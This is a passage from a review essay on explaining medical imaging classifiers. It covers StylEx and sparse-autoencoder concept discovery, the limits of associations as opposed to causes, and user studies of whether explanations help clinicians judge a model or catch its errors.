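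Tests on other collections are hard to interpret. On cervical cancers, CLAM's AUC fell to 0.684 without retraining. About 98% of its HPV-positive predictions there were correct, a precision that Qin and colleagues point to as high, but calling every patient positive would have given about 95% because 138 of the 146 were HPV-positive. A third collection contained only HPV-negative patients. These collections can show whether similar tissue appears elsewhere, but they are poorly suited to testing whether the concepts distinguish HPV-positive from HPV-negative tumours.

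### Eight classifiers and a panel of experts

Lang and colleagues have stronger evidence about what classifiers respond to, because StylEx alters one attribute of an image and measures the effect on the classifier's output. They applied it to eight tasks in four steps:

1. Train a classifier and check that it performs well, since a poor one may have learned little about the condition. The researchers aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more.
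2. Train the StylEx generator to redraw the images in a way that preserves the classifier's predictions.
3. Move each of the generator's coordinates up and down, and count the images for which the prediction changes by more than 0.15. Keep the attributes that do this most often.
4. Show the altered images to a panel, which describes each attribute, suggests why it matters to the classifier and proposes follow-up research.

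The panel consisted of machine learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. An ophthalmologist covered the eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist the X-rays.

| Task | AUC | Attribute that raised the prediction | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from the outer eye | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the pupil | Both known |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | 0.791 | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | Known |
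| | | Thicker eyeliner | Confounded |
| High long-term blood sugar, from the outer eye | 0.702 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably confounded |
| | | Paler edge of the eyelid | New hypothesis |
| Smoking, from the retina | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known |
| Male sex, from the retina | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
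| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.969 | Larger left side of the heart; wider or more prominent aorta | Both known |
| | | Exposure of the film | Probably confounded |
| Black race, from the chest X-ray | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| | | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Probably confounded |

About half of these attributes are already known signs, so they can be used to check the method. Lens spokes partly define one type of cataract, so a method that missed them would be hard to trust. Finding wider retinal veins is a slightly different kind of success, because they are associated with smoking but aren't used to diagnose it.

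Four of the eight classifiers had an AUC below the researchers' approximate threshold of 0.8. StylEx can still identify what a weak classifier uses, but the finding is then less informative about the disease. This matters most for the blood sugar classifier, which had the lowest AUC but led to one of the study's most prominent new hypotheses.

To interpret the confounded attributes, the panel needed to know how each set of images was collected. For example, a thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar. This was unexpected, because the ring is more common in older people and long-term blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which sends the sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that older patients who remain in the programme are healthier than average. If so, the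 classifier has learned a pattern from the programme that may not hold in an ordinary clinic.

For the X-rays, the panel suspected that the effect came from portable machines, which hospitals tend to use for their sickest patients and which give less consistent exposure. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the results, darker, overexposed films raised the "abnormal" score, but the abstract and discussion attribute the rise to underexposure. Someone would have to resolve this before using the finding to correct the classifier. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard films.

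The panel also had trouble predicting the direction of effects. Portable films tend to show the collarbones higher up, and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. The panel then pointed out that the portable films in this collection included relatively more White patients. This may well be right, but the panel proposed it after seeing the effect, so the effect doesn't test it. The panel was also reluctant to treat the bone finding as biological, because differences in nutrition or environment could affect bone density.

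Six of the paper's authors, including two who had developed the models, were on the panel. Their knowledge of the data was useful, but it meant the panel wasn't independent. The panel could not describe some of the attributes. Lang and colleagues also warn that large edits can produce unrealistic images. The method works best on images with a standard layout and is harder to apply to clinical photographs of skin, which vary in background, angle and lighting.

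DeGrave and colleagues also used generated images and physicians' judgement to audit skin-lesion classifiers. Lang and colleagues group that work with methods that turn an image of one class into another without separating the attributes that change, so physicians have to work out which visible changes matter.

### From CT scans to later disease

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analysed the embeddings of three general-purpose models, which process abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They wanted to find out whether patterns in the embeddings predict later disease, not to explain a classifier. The study gives strong evidence that many of the patterns recur in other patients, but not that any diagnostic classifier uses them.

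The data came from 41,628 patients in four groups. The researchers searched for patterns in one group of 14,652 patients at Stanford:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each type of data, which gave 4,285 features. Of these, 343 came from the scans, 3,315 from the reports and 627 from the laboratory results.
2. They tested every feature against 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan. This meant 604,185 tests.
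3. They kept an association only if the feature raised the risk and the p-value was at most 0.05/604,185, or about 0.00000008. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 30,000 false results.

This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which the researchers call concepts. About half of the associations (2,251) involved concepts from the scans.

They measured each association as the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in the concept. For example, a concept from the reports that stands for cirrhosis (a scarred liver) had an odds ratio of 2.45 for later liver cancer. If the odds of liver cancer are 1 to 100 at the concept's average value, they are 2.45 to 100 one standard deviation above it.

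The researchers then looked for the same associations in three other groups, without retraining the autoencoders:

| Group | Patients | Associations tested | Share that reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 (scans and reports only) | 54.7% |

An association counted as reproduced if it had the same direction and passed a less strict statistical test. These percentages depend partly on the size of the group, because a small group can fail to confirm a real association. That may be why the percentage was higher at the community hospital than at the original one. The strength of an association could also differ between groups. The odds ratio for cirrhosis and liver cancer was 2.55 in the second Stanford group, but 1.73 at the community hospital and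 1.64 at the Mayo Clinic.

Most of the findings Holland and colleagues describe in detail are familiar to doctors. Cirrhosis predicted high pressure in the veins to the liver, and concepts for hardened arteries predicted heart disease. The scans sometimes provided information that the reports did not. Five scan concepts for hardened or calcified arteries still predicted dementia after adjustment for a radiologist's list of risk factors, with an odds ratio of 1.41, while seven similar concepts from the reports did not.

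There were also failures. A concept for cancer that had spread was associated with 32 later conditions. Of these associations, 25 replicated in the second Stanford group and 26 at the community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers suspect this is because hospitals record diagnoses differently. No concept from the scans or reports captured the progression of kidney disease. Cholesterol concepts also did not emerge as major markers of heart disease, perhaps because many patients took statins.

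Some concepts represented tubes, drains and the effects of surgery. A classifier that uses the whole embedding could rely on these as shortcuts, because they indicate what treatment a patient has received. The analysis does not show that any existing classifier does this, but separating these concepts lets a developer test for it.

### Why these are associations and not causes

Liver disease offers a simple example. Cirrhosis can cause fluid to collect in the abdomen, which is called ascites, and it also raises the risk of liver cancer. These are invented figures for 1,000 patients:

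| | Patients | Later liver cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis and ascites | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Cirrhosis without ascites | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Ascites without cirrhosis | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Neither | 850 | 17 | 2% |

Overall, 6 of the 100 patients with ascites develop liver cancer (6%), compared with 22 of the 900 without it (2.4%). Ascites predicts cancer only because patients with ascites are more likely to have cirrhosis. Ascites makes no difference to the cancer rate among patients with cirrhosis or among those without cirrhosis.

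Finding the same association in another hospital wouldn't remove this problem, because cirrhosis causes ascites and raises the risk of cancer there too. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol and smoking, and for up to ten other concepts. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant in the discovery group. The scan concept for ascites lost 54 of its 68 associations.

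Adjustment can account only for factors that were measured and included. The researchers did not adjust for any concept whose correlation with the tested concept was 0.35 or more. Such a concept might be another version of the tested concept or a consequence of it, and adjusting for it could hide a real effect. But it might also be a common cause of the tested concept and the outcome. For an enlarged spleen, the rule excluded liver disease. The association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer remained after adjustment in all four groups, but weakened when the researchers manually added cirrhosis and other liver findings. They chose the 0.35 threshold by inspecting examples and acknowledge that the results were sensitive to it.

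The way hospitals collect data causes further problems. All the patients had an abdominal CT scan, usually because a doctor suspected something was wrong, so the associations may not apply to people in general. Diagnoses are dated by when someone recorded them, so the disease may already have been present when the patient was scanned. Two laboratory concepts reflected abnormal heart recordings and predicted later heart problems, but doctors may have ordered those recordings because they already suspected heart disease. The analysis also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treated every scan as independent even though some patients had more than one.

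StylEx can support one kind of causal claim about the classifier that Glyph can't. When the researchers change the exposure of an X-ray and the classifier's score rises, the edit caused the rise. This doesn't show what made the patient ill, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method wasn't designed to find the causes of disease.

### How far have the new hypotheses got?

In the StylEx study, Lang and colleagues proposed that a paler eyelid edge may be a sign of high blood sugar. The panel attributed this to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed make-up, hygiene and irritation as possible explanations. Lang and colleagues did not examine the glands or measure eyelid colour in a new group of patients, and they advise against screening with this feature alone. They also left open whether differences in short-sightedness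 or eye pigmentation explain the finding about the vessels behind the retina.

Glyph's candidates have passed more statistical tests. One scan concept corresponds to severely distended, fluid-filled bowel loops and predicted infections including pneumonia and sepsis. Radiologists had not consistently mentioned these loops in their reports, so the concept adds information that doctors might otherwise miss. Earlier research had already shown that a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape from the gut, so the idea behind the concept isn't new.

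The most unusual candidate, a scan concept labelled I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other concept. Of these associations, 91, 93 and 73 reproduced in the other three groups. After adjustment, 52 of the 96 remained in the discovery group, covering every category of disease in the study. The researchers hid small cubes of 15 scans to see which parts mattered, and found that the concept depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, the veins that serve them and the first part of the small intestine.

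Nobody knows what I87 represents. It is more common in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but this did not explain its associations, and neither did cirrhosis or a liver transplant. Holland and colleagues say it may be a "previously unrecognized imaging phenotype", meaning a visible pattern that doctors have not yet described. It could also be a mixture of several known findings, as they accept some concepts are. Since I87 predicts illness in every part of the body, it may also be a general sign of poor health.

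The evidence that such concepts are new is also limited. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers about 21 of the diseases and extracted 411 known markers to compare with Glyph's concepts. But the search kept only papers from leading journals or with at least 50 citations, so specialists could already know of a marker that is missing from the list. Adding ten concepts per disease to the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), and there was none for dementia.

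Neither study confirmed a new sign of disease. Holland and colleagues call for studies that define the diagnoses in advance and follow patients forward in time. Radiologists would first need a description of I87 precise enough for two of them to find the pattern in the same scans without the model's help.

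## Do the explanations help people, clinicians included, judge a model?

People can recognise a concept immediately and still misjudge the classifier that uses it. The user studies for ACE, HU-MCD and StylEx tested whether people could recognise the concepts, not whether the concepts helped them judge the classifier.

Studies of judgement measure several outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- **Liking:** whether users find an explanation clear or useful, or prefer it to another.
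- **Trust:** whether they become more willing to rely on the model.
- **Prediction:** whether they can tell what the model relies on, or what it will answer for a new image.
- **Decisions:** whether doctors who see the explanation make more correct diagnoses.

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often understood less than they thought. More trust isn't always better. *From resistance to reliance*, on radiologists' trust in AI, points out that relying on it too much or too little can harm patients.

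### Finding out what a classifier relies on

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether lay people could discover a classifier's biases. The researchers drew two kinds of abstract animal that differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also correlated with the class, while the background and posture did not. The researchers changed one property at a time and confirmed that the network relied mostly on the legs, then on colour, and less on block shape.

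Each participant saw one of three displays, all with the same number of images:

- **Sorted images:** 50 pictures in five columns, ordered by the network's score, with no explanation.
- **Counterfactual images:** rows in which an animal gradually changes as its score rises.
- **Discovered concepts:** example images for five concepts, with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network, where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, after removing those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

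| Correct answers | All five | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

People who saw the discovered concepts did worse than guessing on every property, and four in five of them thought the background mattered. Many expected a relevant property to be highlighted completely and by itself, but the highlighted region often covered the whole animal. Such a region can't show whether colour or shape mattered, and heatmaps have the same limitation.

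Counterfactual images weren't significantly better than sorted images overall, although they helped more people discover the colour bias. The study used an invertible network, which can turn its activations back into an image exactly, so no separate generator could distort the edits. Even so, the background changed slightly along the rows. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant.

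The result for concepts is a serious warning, but it comes from one method and one type of display. Sixt and colleagues designed the images to be difficult for methods that highlight regions, and they predicted that concepts would do badly. They extracted the concepts by matrix factorisation, much as ICE does, and then chose the five that correlated best with the network's score. These correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so the concepts might have misled people in any display. The good result for sorted images may be more useful, because any developer can make such a grid and compare a new method with it.

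### Predicting what a classifier will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for a different test. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, which did not depend on the classifier.

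The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used two species of fox that a standard network often confuses, and half of the images were ones it had misclassified. These are the shares of correct predictions in the final round:

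| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map of eye-catching areas | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Input gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and both gradient methods helped significantly with the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

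The first result fits the view that heatmaps are good at exposing a shortcut confined to one place. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know what the network detected in the highlighted area, not just where to look. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. However, this pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

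Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness. The more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. Deletion scores therefore can't replace a user study. A user study can't replace deletion scores either, because people can learn to predict a classifier's answers from an explanation that describes its workings incorrectly.

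### Five gastroenterologists and three methods

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports what five specialists thought of explanations for a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The doctors saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores for "polyp" and "instrument", and the results of concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP treats each channel of a layer as a concept and draws a separate heatmap for it. An extension called PCX groups images by the channels that mattered for their predictions, without naming the groups.

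Four of the five wanted some kind of explanation, but they disagreed about which. One preferred Grad-CAM, one preferred a table of PCX's groups and their concepts, and one would choose between Grad-CAM and CRP depending on the purpose. Another wanted Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together. The fifth wanted no explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists. These answers don't support the claim that gastroenterologists prefer concept-based explanations, although Ud Din and colleagues appear to cite this study as evidence for it.

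The doctors largely agreed on what PCX's unnamed groups represented, so discovered concepts can make sense to specialists. One group contained polyps dyed blue. A doctor said that computer tools often struggle when a polyp's appearance changes during a procedure. Because the dyed polyps formed a separate group, this network might have the same problem.

The explanations also helped the researchers find a shortcut. CRP indicated that the network treated instruments as a sign of a normal image, whereas TCAV had found the instrument concept insignificant. To check, the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The study gives fairly good evidence that explanations can help developers judge a model. The researchers collected only opinions from the doctors, so the study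 can't show whether the explanations would have helped them judge the model or their patients better.

### Do doctors make better diagnoses?

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether explanations help clinicians judge a model. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw each image with only the classifier's diagnosis. They then saw the same images with an added explanation, which named a sign the classifier had detected and marked its location. The signs came from a list that dermatologists already use, so the study tested known concepts.

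The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain is statistically significant but small: each image is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average dermatologist classified less than half an additional image correctly. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Every dermatologist saw the diagnoses without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because radiology studies have found that doctors remember medical images poorly. The same group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found more trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy over AI without explanations. The researchers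 suggest the newer system did better partly because it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, instead of all of them.

Ud Din and colleagues' review covers many more studies. It counts how many of those that measured an outcome directly found a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
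| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

The figure for decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. In one study that the reviewers counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the heatmap's extra 0.8 points were not significant. The reviewed studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias.

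Results from hospitals are scarce. In one emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients and did not change their diagnoses. Since the predictions had no effect either, this trial provides little evidence about the heatmaps.

### When the classifier is wrong

An explanation can raise a doctor's average accuracy while making her worse at catching the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 skin lesions, and the doctor either accepts or reverses each diagnosis:

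| | Correct advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice reversed (of 10) | Correct diagnoses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| With explanations | 88 | 1 | 89 |

Her accuracy rises by three points, but she now catches one instead of six of the classifier's ten errors. If the classifier later became less accurate, for example because the clinic bought a new camera, she would be less able to notice.

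In the melanoma trial's 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the classifier 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. They may have judged its advice better or simply followed it more often, and the trial's main result doesn't show which. Comparing their accuracy with and without explanations, separately for correct and incorrect advice, would help distinguish the two.

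Some experiments in the review did test what happens when the AI is wrong. In one study that deliberately included misclassified cases, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed explanations from the AI. The extra detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

The review also describes an experiment outside its main count, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, so a flaw in an attribution method can't account for the result.

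Explanations based on concepts do not necessarily help people judge a model. Six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions when they saw scores for individual attributes together with learned example images. Concepts looked better than heatmaps in two small studies of prostate scans, but the studies had different designs. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly. In the other, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on concepts reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. Most of the evidence on concepts in the review also concerns concepts that people had named in advance.

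Explanations that make doctors compare alternatives seem more promising. One system presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the ten clinicians who used it became more accurate and better at judging when to trust it. Another showed similar past cases to 16 readers, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which the format of explanations written by language models had a similar effect. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

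### Do clinicians need explanations before they trust a model?

Many clinicians say that explanations matter to them. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* notes that worries about transparency and trust have held back the use of AI in hospitals. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies, little or no effect in two, and no clear answer in one. One study it reviews surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI when they found its results easier to understand.

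Such findings suggest that explanations can increase trust, but not that trust requires them. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would trust AI assessments to a high or fairly high degree. Some wanted proof that the system performed at least as well as a radiologist and had been thoroughly tested on their own clinic's equipment. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, only a quarter of Australian dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer. When they rated what they needed to know before trusting it, 91% considered its accuracy essential or highly important, 90% its limitations, and 82% the data and patients behind it. Above all, these doctors want evidence about performance, which a heatmap or a list of concepts doesn't provide.

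Critics go further and argue that thorough validation matters more than explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* makes this case, noting that doctors already use information from reliable sources without knowing exactly how it was produced. It also warns that a doctor may mistake a correlation the model has learned for a cause of disease, and that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. The experiments on wrong advice give this last point some support.

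But validation can miss a shortcut if the test images contain it too. Storås and colleagues' network was 88% accurate on images from other collections. All 50 normal images in that test came from a collection of pictures with instruments, compared with 20 of the 50 abnormal ones. A network that treated instruments as a sign of "normal" would therefore have scored better on this test. Accuracy on these images couldn't reveal the shortcut, but CRP pointed to it and the test with pasted instruments confirmed it.

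This is a good argument for using explanations while developing and testing a classifier, but a weaker one for showing them to a doctor during every examination, when she has little time and no easy way to check them. A doctor may still need reasons when a decision has serious consequences. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review, describes the view that the need for explanation grows with the stakes. It also reports Kempt and colleagues' counterargument that regions with few specialists may be justified in accepting less explanation if AI gives more people access to care.

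Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators against assuming that any explanation makes a system safer. A system could satisfy a rule that required only a heatmap even if its users caught fewer of its errors.
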